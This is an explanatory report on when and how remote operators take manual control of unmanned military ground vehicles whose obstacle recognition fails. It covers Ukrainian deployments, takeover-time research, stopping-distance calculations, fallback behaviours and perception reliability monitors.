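# Taking manual control of unmanned vehicles when obstacle recognition fails

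## How unmanned vehicles at the front are driven, and when a person must take over

An unmanned ground vehicle is a wheeled or tracked machine with no crew on board, which a person controls from a distance. Armies also operate unmanned boats and aircraft. All of these increasingly steer themselves for part of a trip, using software that recognises obstacles in sensor data. An operator supervises one or more vehicles remotely and must steer by joystick when the software becomes unreliable. This switch from software to manual steering is called a takeover.

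Much of the recent combat experience with ground vehicles comes from Ukraine. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, the country's Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, 25,143 in August, and 111,377 over the eight months. The monthly increase grew from about 3,000 missions in May to about 5,200 in August. These totals cover all kinds of missions, and operators presumably drove the great majority of them by hand.

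On most missions, robots bring ammunition, food, water and equipment to positions that ordinary vehicles cannot safely reach, or carry wounded soldiers back. Less often, they clear or lay mines, or carry a gun turret in an assault. *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the same machines now also bring civilians out of contested ground.

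A steering error matters more when the vehicle is large or has people on it. *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a car-sized robot that hauls 1.5 tons and can evacuate three wounded soldiers at once. *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) reports that many American ground robots are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. Tipping one into a ditch would therefore probably cost an army more.

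### The vehicle, the link and the control station

A typical cargo robot is a low platform with electric motors, a battery, a small computer, a radio and one or more cameras. The TerMIT, a tracked vehicle from the Ukrainian company Tencore, is one example. Vehicles that drive at night often have a thermal camera, which forms an image from heat instead of visible light. Some have a lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses.

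The radio link carries video and status data from the vehicle to the operator, and commands the other way. Depending on the unit and the place, it may run over a direct radio, a relay on a mast or a drone, a mobile network, or a satellite terminal such as Starlink. Video needs far more capacity than joystick commands, so when the link weakens, the video usually degrades first. It blurs, freezes or arrives late, while commands may still get through. The operator can then be steering by a view of where the vehicle was a second ago. Link delay is the time that video takes to reach the operator, or a command to reach the vehicle.

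The simplest control station is a laptop or tablet with a hand controller, in a cellar or dugout some kilometres back. The operator pushes the joystick forward to set the speed and sideways to turn, which a tracked vehicle does by running one track faster than the other. A low-mounted camera shows the operator only part of the surroundings, and the operator cannot feel the vehicle tilt or its tracks slip. The operator may therefore notice soft ground only when the picture stops moving, whereas a driver in the vehicle would notice it almost at once.

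### Three ways of driving

In direct remote driving, the operator steers the whole way and spots obstacles by eye, without recognition software. This is tiring. Manual control demands long concentration, and a mistake can cause the mission to fail, according to 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах*, a Ukrainian news report from October 2026. The operator also needs a working link to the vehicle throughout the drive.

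Takeovers happen in supervised self-driving, where software steers along a planned route while the operator watches and can step in. Supervised arrangements vary widely, and engineers classify them by level of automation, meaning how much of the driving the software does. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, defined ten levels, ranging from the human doing everything to the computer acting regardless of human input. Supervised vehicles at the front fall somewhere in the middle. For example, the operator might choose the route and the speed for each stretch while the software steers.

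The third way is self-driving without a link. The vehicle keeps driving although nobody can see its video or send it commands, so nobody can take over. If obstacle recognition fails while the link is down, the vehicle can only rely on its holding behaviour, which is what it does by itself until the operator's first command arrives, such as slowing, stopping or retreating.

A vehicle can switch from one of these modes to another without anyone choosing it. A supervised vehicle that drives into a ravine or within range of a jammer loses its link to the operator, and if its software cannot drive alone, it stops.

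Self-driving came later to ground vehicles than to aircraft. *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines* (Hartman, Philips and Panter, 2026) describes a long lag that is only now starting to close, though Hartman and Philips are both from companies in the field and so have some interest in saying that it is closing. Ground vehicles lagged because they meet something they have to classify every few metres, while a drone at a hundred metres has mostly empty air in front of it.

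### How software tells passable ground from impassable

An obstacle-recognition model is trained software that turns camera, thermal or laser data into a judgement of what the vehicle can and cannot drive through. To train one, engineers collect images or laser scans from many drives and mark what each part shows: track, bush, wall, water. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the marks as closely as possible. Designs differ, but on the road the process usually runs roughly like this, several times a second:

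1. The sensors measure. A camera delivers a grid of colour and brightness values. A lidar delivers distances: light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from an object 15 metres away, half of the 30 metres that the light travelled.
2. The model gives each patch of the image, or each laser point, a score. In the simplest case this is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how likely the patch is to be impassable.
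3. The software places the scores on a flat map of the surroundings, which it divides into small squares. Where it has laser data it also adds height, since a step of ten centimetres and a step of sixty are different problems.
4. It compares each square with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a square that scores 0.7 is blocked and one that scores 0.3 is open.
5. A planning program looks for a strip of open squares wide enough for the vehicle and steers along it. If there is none, a preset rule applies.

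Tencore described its AI KIT, a self-driving module for the TerMIT robot, to the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi for *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Off-road, the module searches for a route or for tracks left by other vehicles. It rates how passable the path is, and a predefined algorithm determines whether the robot can go on and what it does if it cannot. The module treats a fallen tree or a damaged vehicle as an obstacle because of its size and nature, without having to identify it. At night and in bad weather, it relies on a thermal camera.

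Leaving out identification is a sensible choice for a battlefield, which is full of things that nobody would think to put in a list of categories. A robot that has to get past a heap in the road doesn't need to know what the heap used to be. But the module still has to judge an obstacle's "nature" correctly, because half a metre of concrete stops a vehicle and half a metre of grass doesn't. Tencore's description includes no error rates, so it is hard to know how well the module tells such things apart.

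### How recognition goes wrong

Obstacle recognition sometimes fails because the sensor data is poor. Smoke and dust scatter light, so a camera image loses contrast, and laser pulses may bounce off the cloud, which then shows up as a solid wall. At night an ordinary camera produces mostly noise. A thermal camera helps, but around dawn and dusk a log or a wreck tends to cool to the temperature of the surrounding soil and almost disappear from the image. Mud on the lens hides the same part of the view in every frame, possibly for the rest of the trip.

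In other cases the software misinterprets good sensor data. Tall grass registers as solid on a laser scan, although a tracked vehicle can push through it, and it can also hide a stump or a shell hole. Still water reflects the sky, returns few laser echoes, and shows no sign of its depth. A model trained on intact cars and healthy trees may give a low obstacle score to wreckage such as twisted sheet metal, loose cable or netting, because nothing in its training data resembled it. Unmanned boats have similar problems with waves, glare and half-submerged debris.

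These problems lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, such as marking a square as blocked when it holds only grass. A miss is the absence of a warning when something is wrong, such as marking a square as open when it holds a crater. Both terms also apply to the warnings that a vehicle later sends its operator. Designers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. If they lower it from 0.5 to 0.3, the vehicle will avoid more real obstacles but also stop for more bushes.

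The threshold cannot catch a silent failure, an error that gives no sign of uncertainty. Suppose a trench lies under camouflage netting and the model scores the netting at 0.02, about what it would give an open road. No reasonable threshold would flag that score, so the planner steers straight on and the operator's display shows a clear path. Engineers can add a reliability monitor, which separately checks whether the model is reliable at that moment. Without one, the only safeguard is a person who happens to be watching the video and recognises what the model missed.

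### The person who only watches

How well the operator works as a safeguard depends on situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what those things mean and what will happen next. The psychologist Mica Endsley described these as three levels, and the second and third are harder to reach during a takeover. An operator who glances at the screen can immediately see a dark shape on the left, but takes longer to work out that it is the edge of a ditch and that the vehicle will slide into it if it keeps turning.

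Someone who has been watching software drive may not know all this, whereas someone who has been driving by hand for ten minutes already does, because every correction of the joystick depended on it. A person who only monitors an automatic system is slow to understand a sudden failure and act on it, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), a laboratory study using a navigation task unrelated to military vehicles. An expert system helped participants make decisions and then failed. Situation awareness was lower under automation, and people with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively following it. Participants who had kept more control lost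 less situation awareness.

Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that as automation in industrial plants improves, operators get less practice and are left with the hard cases. The same problem applies to unmanned vehicles. An operator whose vehicle needs help every two minutes stays alert and in practice, but one whose vehicle needs help once a night will probably be worse at giving it, and is likely to face a difficult situation because the software has handled all the easy ones.

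### Self-driving at the Ukrainian front in late 2026

By December 2026 Ukrainian units had described two combat missions in which software did much of the driving. In late August the 429th Achilles Unmanned Systems Brigade sent out TerMIT robots with AI KIT modules on a route that took 17 hours, Tencore told Militarnyi. The account does not include the distance or how many times an operator took over. Tencore also said it was still working on letting the robots continue without operator input, communications or GPS, and that most of the missions units have asked for would need this ability. This suggests that the August mission was supervised self-driving, though Tencore did not describe it that way.

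The Lava Unmanned Systems Regiment of the National Guard's Khartiia corps ran the second mission in the Kharkiv sector and made it public in late October. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), the vehicle drove 93% of a 20-kilometre supply route by itself, and the operator took control for a 1.4-kilometre stretch. Another robot had scanned the route with lidar beforehand, and the unit had used the scan to build a three-dimensional model of the terrain. During the mission, cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software chose the manoeuvres. The operator could correct the route and set the speed for each section.

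A map of this kind makes recognition easier because the software already has the shape of the ground and uses the cameras mainly to detect changes. But someone must first get a scanning robot along the same dangerous road, and a single night of shelling can leave craters and wrecks that the map doesn't show.

InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Radio Svoboda interview with Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, reports that the operator took over just before dense vegetation. The operator seems to have seen the takeover coming. It is unclear whether the vehicle sent a takeover request, a signal that asks the operator to take control, or the operator decided that the software would not cope. Either way, this is much easier to handle than a sudden failure on what looked like clear road, which none of the reports of the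 Lava drive mentions.

The 93% figure should also be treated with caution. Kopach told 24 Канал in October that the trial had confirmed that such systems were ready for real combat conditions. A month later, according to InternetUA, he said the software could manage only 20 to 30% of typical routes by itself on average, because of difficult terrain and barriers. It is unclear whether he meant a share of the routes or of their length. If he meant length, the operator of a 20-kilometre run would on average have to drive 14 to 16 kilometres by hand, ten times as much as on the showcase route. All these numbers come from the unit, which helped to set the technical requirements for the software and ran the field tests. The lower figure is perhaps more believable, as the unit had no obvious reason to understate its own project's performance.

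Both missions have been called a world or Ukrainian first, but they cannot both be first. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, points out that Tencore itself had said only "maybe" in an interview published on 11 November. The order hardly matters for takeovers. It matters more that such trips were still new enough in late 2026 to make the news individually, in a war with 25,000 ground-robot missions a month.

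### What is different at the front

On a civilian road, a self-driving car that cannot make sense of the scene can usually slow down and pull over, which is safe or nearly so. At the front, a stopped vehicle is an easy target, and so is any wounded soldier it is carrying. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a Khartiia robot commander said that robots that used to complete 12 to 15 missions lasted only three or four near Kupiansk by August 2026, because of mines and FPV drones (small attack drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera). InternetUA gives the same figure for active sectors generally, but it comes from the same corps, so it is not really independent confirmation.

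If a robot lasts three or four missions on average, the chance of losing it on any one mission is something like 25 to 33%, up from about 7 or 8% before. This higher risk changes what counts as a good takeover. A rule that halts the vehicle at every doubtful bush would prevent collisions but might well lose more vehicles, because each halt gives a drone pilot more time to attack, while a rule that never halts will send some vehicles into craters. The right balance between halting and continuing depends on how many drones are overhead that day, which the obstacle-recognition model cannot measure.

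Another difference is that the operator may lose the video link just as the software fails, because both sides jam radio signals and terrain blocks them. The two failures can have the same cause, such as a low, wet hollow surrounded by thick brush. According to Militarnyi, the Lava unit sees less dependence on a continuous link, including Starlink, as one advantage of self-driving. This advantage holds as long as the software copes, but when it fails, a weak link can keep the operator from helping.

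Finally, the operator has other things to do. Kopach describes the new role as that of a dispatcher instead of a driver, and the eventual goal is for one person to handle several vehicles. Even with a single vehicle, Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones while the robot drove. That is probably the best reason to let software steer, since such threats destroy most of these machines. But it also means the operator may well be watching for drones when the software misses a crater.

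## How much time a takeover needs and what the vehicle does meanwhile

A takeover works only if the operator's command reaches the vehicle before the vehicle reaches the obstacle. The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of failure to the last moment at which a correct command still avoids harm. A unit can calculate it before a mission from the vehicle's speed, sensor range and brakes, but it is harder to predict how much of that time an operator will use.

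### Working out the distance

After obstacle recognition goes wrong, the reliability monitor needs a moment to detect it. The warning and the video then travel to the operator, who has to look, understand the scene and move the joystick, and the command travels back. All this time the vehicle rolls on at its old speed. Only then does it brake. A vehicle that slows down evenly takes speed ÷ braking seconds to stop, at half its original speed on average, so it covers speed² ÷ (2 × braking) metres. The whole distance is:

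distance needed = speed × (monitor time + delay to the operator + human response + delay to the vehicle) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Suppose a cargo robot drives at 4 metres per second (m/s), about 14 km/h. Its monitor takes 0.5 seconds, the link delay is 0.3 seconds each way, the operator needs 5 seconds, and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². The delays add up to 6.1 seconds, or 24.4 metres, and braking adds 4 metres, so the robot needs 28.4 metres to stop. If its software recognises obstacles only at 20 metres, the robot hits the obstacle at full speed after five seconds, about a second before the command to stop arrives.

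The robot must start braking 4 metres before the obstacle, which leaves 16 metres, or 4 seconds, of travel. The monitor and the link use 1.1 of those seconds, so the operator has 2.9 seconds.

One remedy is to drive more slowly. With 20 metres of warning, the formula allows a top speed of about 2.9 m/s, at which a 20-kilometre supply run takes 115 minutes instead of 83. Alternatively, the robot can brake by itself as soon as the monitor warns, so the operator's reaction time no longer affects whether it collides. Stopping this way takes 6 metres, 2 for the monitor and 4 for the brakes. The operator still has to get the robot moving again, and it may be exposed to attack from the air while it is stationary.

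The operator accounts for 20 of the 28.4 metres, so improving anything else helps little. Halving the link delay saves 1.2 metres, and doubling the braking saves 2. Worse conditions can easily add more than that. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about half of the robot's braking, which doubles the stopping distance to 8 metres.

The assumed link delay is probably realistic for a good connection and too short for a jammed one. Europe's Rail's *D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) reports that video arrived 150 to 200 milliseconds late in a civilian trial of a remotely driven train. Slow steering can add to the delay. In tests of a remotely driven road vehicle, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the network and the steering system together could take up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, and considered the vehicle safe only below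 20 km/h. At 4 m/s, a vehicle travels 3 metres in the old direction during a 750-millisecond delay.

The 20-metre warning distance also varies, because smoke or darkness that causes the model to make errors usually shortens the distance at which it recognises anything. If that distance falls to 10 metres, a robot that depends on its operator can safely drive at only about 1.5 m/s, while one that brakes by itself can still drive at 4 m/s, provided the monitor works.

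### How quickly car drivers respond

The five seconds for the operator are an assumption. Most of the evidence for checking it comes from studies in driving simulators, where people take the wheel when a self-driving car reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was counted from the request, or from the event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button, and it averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental results. A robot whose operator responded that fast would stop after 19.3 metres, 70 centimetres short of the obstacle.

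That average is an unsafe basis for planning. The results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and almost all of them were group averages. Zhang and colleagues point out that collisions come from the slowest individuals. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. The researchers therefore warn against using their figures to decide what time budget is safe.

A made-up example shows how much slow responses matter. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail typical of human response times, with a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 seconds. About 42% of takeovers then take longer than 5 seconds, and one in twenty takes longer than about 8.8 seconds. For the operator to take over in time in 19 cases out of 20, the robot in the running example can drive no faster than 1.9 m/s.

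People also take longer to respond when they have more time. In the pooled studies, the average was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or the experimenters had asked for the fastest possible reaction, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. A slow response in a calm experiment is therefore weak evidence that the driver could not have been faster, and a fast response may only mean that the driver had little time. In some studies, drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

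In the meta-analysis, holding a device such as a phone also added an average of 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, and holding a tablet or handheld radio presumably slows a military operator too. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. That is encouraging for training, but most of the studies tested each participant more than once, so their averages understate how long a takeover takes for someone facing their first failure in weeks.

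Averages are little help in predicting whether a particular takeover will end in a crash. To make such predictions, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, fitted regression models to 753 simulator takeovers and tested them on another 729, mostly from unrelated researchers. The models predicted takeover time, crash probability and the minimum time to collision accurately, but braking only moderately well. The time budget, traffic density and practice had the most influence, while the driver's age and the task the driver was doing beforehand had little.

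An army would want this kind of model for its robots because it estimates the chance of a collision from the time budget. According to Zhang and colleagues, two crashed cars blocked the lane in every experiment behind the original models. A driver recognises that at a glance, so the numbers won't carry over. An army would have to fit new models to takeovers logged by its own vehicles, including those in which the operator did nothing.

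### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

An operator can have a hand on the joystick long before knowing which way to push it. Liang (2025) similarly distinguishes motor readiness, when the driver's hands and feet are back in position, from the first conscious input. In the underlying review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, total takeover time varied a great deal, but the time needed to get physically ready was much the same across scenarios. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the time drivers need to understand the situation and decide what to do.

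*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), a real-world study at Newcastle University, measured how quickly remote drivers responded to a 40-tonne electric truck that drove itself between a logistics depot and a car factory in north-east England. When the truck reached its limits, it pulled to a stop and notified the remote driver. Drivers who had been watching the screens took an average of 2.9 seconds to move or speak and 6.1 seconds to make a decision or start driving. When they had been reading on a tablet instead, these times rose to 8.2 and 10.3 seconds.

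Even attentive drivers needed about another three seconds between moving and deciding. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the researchers had few trained remote drivers to choose from. The truck had also already stopped and had a safety driver on board, so nobody had to hurry. The watching drivers might well have taken less than 6.1 seconds if the truck had been approaching a crater. However, timing started only once the driver had authorisation to proceed, so the figures leave out any delay before that.

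Hurrying can also make decisions worse. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared the choices drivers made in a simulated car with the best choices given how those drivers valued safety and time. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best ones. With less time, they fell back on simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding a collision whatever the car suggested. A robot operator with the 2.9 seconds from the running example would probably stop. That may be the right choice for a crater, but the wrong one if the obstacle is a bush and the vehicle is on an open road under drones.

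Remote drivers need more time to take over when the scene is more complicated. In *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, Reisinger (2025) put 47 participants in a remote-driving simulator and varied how early they got information about the situation. Extra lead time helped most in complex traffic. Overlaying sensor data on the video also improved the participants' results.

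Estimates of how long people need to understand a scene again are higher than the car average of 2.72 seconds. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a report on the British government's website, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds from existing studies. For ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* cites suggestions of about 20 seconds or more, even for someone already in the control room.

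The table puts some of these times into the formula, with everything else as in the running example.

| Human response | Seconds | Distance needed at 4 m/s | Top speed with 20 m of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drivers, average (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 | 19 m | 4.1 m/s |
| Assumption in the running example | 5.0 | 28 m | 2.9 m/s |
| Remote truck driver watching the screens, decision (*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles*) | 6.1 | 33 m | 2.5 m/s |
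| The same, reading on a tablet | 10.3 | 50 m | 1.7 m/s |
| Ship control room, suggested minimum (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*) | 20 | 88 m | 0.9 m/s |

An operator who is watching only that vehicle probably needs about five seconds to take over. For an operator who is scanning the sky for drones, ten seconds is more realistic, and the robot would then have to move at little more than walking pace to give a person time to decide.

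Even a prompt command does not end the danger at once. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined takeovers on real roads in cars whose drivers were supposed to be watching. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Among the cases with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

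Some of this is unavoidable, since a closing gap keeps shrinking until the driver has braked enough. But the formula assumes full braking as soon as the command arrives, and people often brake gently at first. If an operator takes a similar 1.2 seconds to brake hard enough, the robot needs up to 5 metres more.

### Why the car figures may not transfer

A remote operator lacks a driver's wide view and feel of the vehicle. Mutzenich (2022) argues that remote operators will inevitably have less situation awareness than someone in the vehicle. An operator may also have to work out which vehicle needs help and where it is before considering the obstacle.

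The obstacles also differ. Simulator studies mostly use stranded cars and roadworks, while a robot operator may have to decide whether a dark patch is a puddle or a hole. That decision probably takes longer, though the robot's low speed partly offsets the delay. Soldiers may also be faster than the average study participant, because they practise takeovers and expect trouble.

Research suggests that military operators of unmanned vehicles take longer to respond when they have other work. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, cites an experiment by Squire and colleagues with a simulated robot game. Switching between tasks slowed operators' responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Basic research on task switching suggests that a chance to prepare can shorten the delay.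 In the running example, the vehicle travels another 12 metres in three extra seconds.

How much the operator was doing before the failure also affects the response. For *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000), David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Mica Endsley had participants control a simulated telerobot, a remotely operated machine for handling nuclear material, at several levels of automation. Sometimes the automation failed and participants had to continue by hand. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but participants recovered better from failures when the automation had left them more of the work.

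Chen and colleagues describe a similar 2008 result from Manzey and colleagues. People did a simulated supervisory task with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. Those who had used the highest level of automation did worse when they had to go back to manual work, and the researchers recommended medium levels of automation where manual skill matters.

Neither experiment involved driving, so it is hard to say how many seconds a medium level would save. Still, an operator who sets the speed for each stretch, as on the Lava regiment's supply run, has a reason to keep looking at the road, though this leaves less time to watch for drones.

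### What the vehicle can do while it waits

If the person may need ten seconds to take over and the road allows only three, the holding behaviour has to cover the remaining time. Most published evidence on such behaviour concerns civilian traffic, so this comparison is largely reasoned from the running example and from conditions at the front.

Slowing down gives the operator much more time. Suppose the robot has 20 metres of warning and the monitor uses up 2 of them. The robot then brakes to 1 m/s within 1.5 seconds, covering less than 4 metres, and can creep towards the suspected obstacle for another 14 seconds before it has to stop. Allowing for the link delay, the operator has almost 15 seconds instead of 2.9, and the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. If the warning was false, the operator has it speed up again.

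Slowing down works only while the ground between the robot and the suspected obstacle is sound. If the monitor warns because the camera no longer gives a usable image, there may be a ditch within the next metre. Slowing down also does little against FPV drones, whose pilots can hit a target moving at 1 m/s about as easily as a stationary one. It may help more against a mortar crew that has to correct its aim between shots.

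Stopping is the safest response to the obstacle itself and the easiest to program. In the example, the vehicle stops within 6 metres of the first sign of failure. But each stop lengthens its time in the open. If a robot makes 30 stops of 20 seconds each on a 20-kilometre run at 4 m/s, the stops add 10 minutes to an 83-minute trip. If its chance of being destroyed would be 30% without the stops, and the danger grows in proportion to time, the stops raise that chance to about 33%. If a stationary robot is three times as likely to be hit in any given minute as a moving one, they raise it to about 38%.

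This estimate is crude, and it doesn't apply to mines because the danger from them doesn't depend on time. But it lets the designer compare stopping with driving on. Thirty stops might lead to the loss of three to eight robots in every hundred missions, so they are worthwhile only if driving on would have wrecked more. Short stops matter too, because the same 30 stops would add half an hour even at 60 seconds each.

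A robot that reverses along its recorded route depends much less on the obstacle-recognition model, because it has just driven over that ground. It also returns to a place where the link worked. But the record has to be accurate, and without GPS, a robot that estimates its position from the movement of its tracks drifts off the route as they slip. Shelling may also have changed the road behind the robot, and a drone pilot may follow it back to the crew.

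Retracing the route takes a supply robot away from the enemy if it is on its way out, but would carry a wounded soldier back towards the front if it is returning. A sensible rule would therefore depend on the leg of the mission, and perhaps limit the retreat to the last hundred metres or to the last spot with cover.

Continuing on another sensor takes the least time. If it is too dark for the ordinary camera, a thermal camera may still show the track. A laser scan from an earlier trip can also help, if the robot's exact position is still known. The second sensor must not fail for the same reason as the first, as a camera and a lidar can in dust. The robot should also drive no faster than the second sensor's range allows. In the example, a robot that brakes by itself needs 6 metres to stop from 4 m/s, so a thermal camera that recognises obstacles at 8 metres would be just about enough on level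 ground.

Seeking cover from drones is the most demanding option for a vehicle that has just lost its ability to judge the ground. A tree line 30 metres to the side is useless if there is a trench in between. Seeking cover makes sense mainly when the crew has already marked hiding places along the route and the robot can reach one over ground that it or a scouting robot has driven before. Trees or a damaged building may also weaken the link, so a hidden robot can be harder to rescue.

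While waiting for an operator to take over, a quadcopter can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying and can only circle or climb. A boat that cuts its engine drifts with the wind and current, perhaps into the obstacle it was avoiding, so it may need to keep its engine running to hold its position.

### When nobody answers or the link is lost

The operator may never respond, for instance because of an injury, a dead screen or another vehicle that needs attention. Each holding behaviour therefore needs a time limit, after which the robot moves to the next step by itself. It slows down, then stops, then retraces its route if the crew allowed that before departure. Tencore's account of the AI KIT mentions a preset rule for a blocked vehicle, and this sequence would fit naturally there. The right limit depends on the threat, since two minutes may be harmless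 at night in fog but far too long on an open road in daylight.

The vehicle usually detects a lost link by monitoring a short signal that the control station repeats many times a second. If the signal is absent for a set time, the software treats the link as lost. A short limit makes the vehicle halt at every brief dropout, while a long one lets it keep driving on an old command. At 4 m/s with a one-second limit, the vehicle travels 4 metres before the brakes start, and it needs 8 metres to stop.

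Most civilian remote-driving projects have the vehicle stop immediately when the link is lost. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, think this choice has had too little scrutiny. They used drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street to simulate a remotely driven car that loses its link and brakes, with a human driver behind it. Substantial braking to a standstill led to high rates of rear-end collisions, because the driver behind can't anticipate a lost connection as they can a red light. Gentler braking gives that driver more time but makes the car more likely to hit something in front or leave its lane.

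The finding matters mainly for convoys, because a single robot on a field track has no vehicles behind it. In a convoy, the lead vehicle should probably warn those behind it before it brakes, over a link that doesn't run through the operator.

Brettin and colleagues also discuss a "free corridor", an idea from researchers in Munich that would suit a robot under manual control. The operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed now, and the operator keeps that path clear while driving. Someone has therefore looked at the ground before the vehicle has to cross it without being able to detect obstacles. In the example, the corridor would be 8 metres long. On a winding track full of debris, an operator may not always be able to keep even that much clear, and people or vehicles can still move into it.

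Jammers and terrain are obvious causes of a lost link at the front, but an overloaded network can also cause one. In the trial by Europe's Rail, a festival crowd loaded the mobile network so heavily that remote driving became impossible. A unit can plan for such losses by noting where the link failed on earlier runs and having the robot slow down or request a decision before it reaches those places.

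If the link is lost, the robot can drive on as long as its obstacle-recognition model still works and the crew approved this beforehand. An ordinary driver-assistance system is not enough, because it relies on a supervisor to catch its errors. If recognition fails as well, nobody can judge the ground ahead, and the robot has information only about the ground it has already crossed.

The table gives one reasonable set of rules for a ground robot. A unit would have to adjust them for the route, the load and the drones overhead.

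| What has happened | First action | If no command arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor warns of something ahead, nearer ground looks sound, link works | Slow to about 1 m/s and send a takeover request | Stop while there is still room, then retrace to the last covered spot |
| An obstacle is close, or the sensors are blind | Brake at once and send a takeover request | Retrace along the recorded track |
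| One sensor fails, another still works | Continue at a speed that suits the second sensor and tell the operator | Carry on until the second sensor also becomes unreliable |
| The link fails, recognition works | Continue if the crew approved it, otherwise stop | Retrace to the last place with a link |
| The link and recognition both fail | Stop | Retrace slowly if the track record is good, otherwise stay put |
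| The robot is carrying a wounded soldier back and recognition fails | Slow down or stop, as above | Retrace only as far as the nearest cover |

Every row applies only if something on board has detected the failure. If nothing detects it, the robot in the example crosses its 20 metres in five seconds without slowing, and no holding behaviour starts.

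## Detecting that obstacle recognition is failing

The running example assumed that a warning arrives half a second after obstacle recognition fails. The reliability monitor continuously calculates how doubtful the model's output is and issues this warning when the result passes a threshold. Monitors differ mainly in what they measure, and every kind misses some failures.

### Why the model's own score is not enough

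The easiest measurement to obtain is the score that the obstacle-recognition model already produces. A score of 0.5 means the model gives even odds that a square contains an obstacle, so the vehicle could issue a warning whenever many squares ahead score between, for example, 0.3 and 0.7. This would detect scenes where the model is uncertain, but not silent failures such as the netting that scored 0.02.

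An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a confidence score, so if it overlooks a stump, there is no score to check. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for laser-based object detection in self-driving cars, gives this as a reason why confidence alone cannot reveal missed objects. It adds that detectors often make wrong predictions with high confidence.

The model gives high-confidence scores in strange scenes because training pushes its scores towards 0 or 1 and provides no third answer for things that were not in the training data. It scores those things by their resemblance to familiar ones.

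### Faulty sensors and unsuitable conditions

The simplest monitors check only whether the sensor data are usable. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle that checks for corrupted data and low update rates. It also reports that direct sunlight entering the lens saturates the image, so the camera needs different settings than on an overcast day. A monitor can detect saturation by counting the pixels at maximum brightness, and mud on the lens by looking for pixels that stay the same while the vehicle moves. These checks need little computing power and can react within a few frames, but they can't detect failures in which the image is good and the recognition model's output is wrong.

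A related check compares the current conditions with those the designers planned for, such as daylight, a dry track and a top speed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of three tasks, alongside detecting unfamiliar input and detecting input on which the particular model will fail. The researchers' application is software that finds the runway when an aircraft lands. They point out that a check on conditions may miss failures that happen within the permitted limits.

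### Uncertainty and ensembles

A model's scores are more useful if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. To check this, engineers collect all the squares that scored about 0.7 on test drives and count how many were impassable. If only half were, they lower those scores to about 0.5. This takes little computation, but the calibration holds only for terrain like that of the test drives.

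An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, for instance from different random starting values. Each model scores the same square, and the monitor measures the spread of the scores. Suppose five models give a reed-covered shell hole 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, which the planner would treat as open ground, but the standard deviation of 0.26 shows that the scores vary widely. To save computing resources, engineers can instead run one model several times, switching off random parts of it each time.

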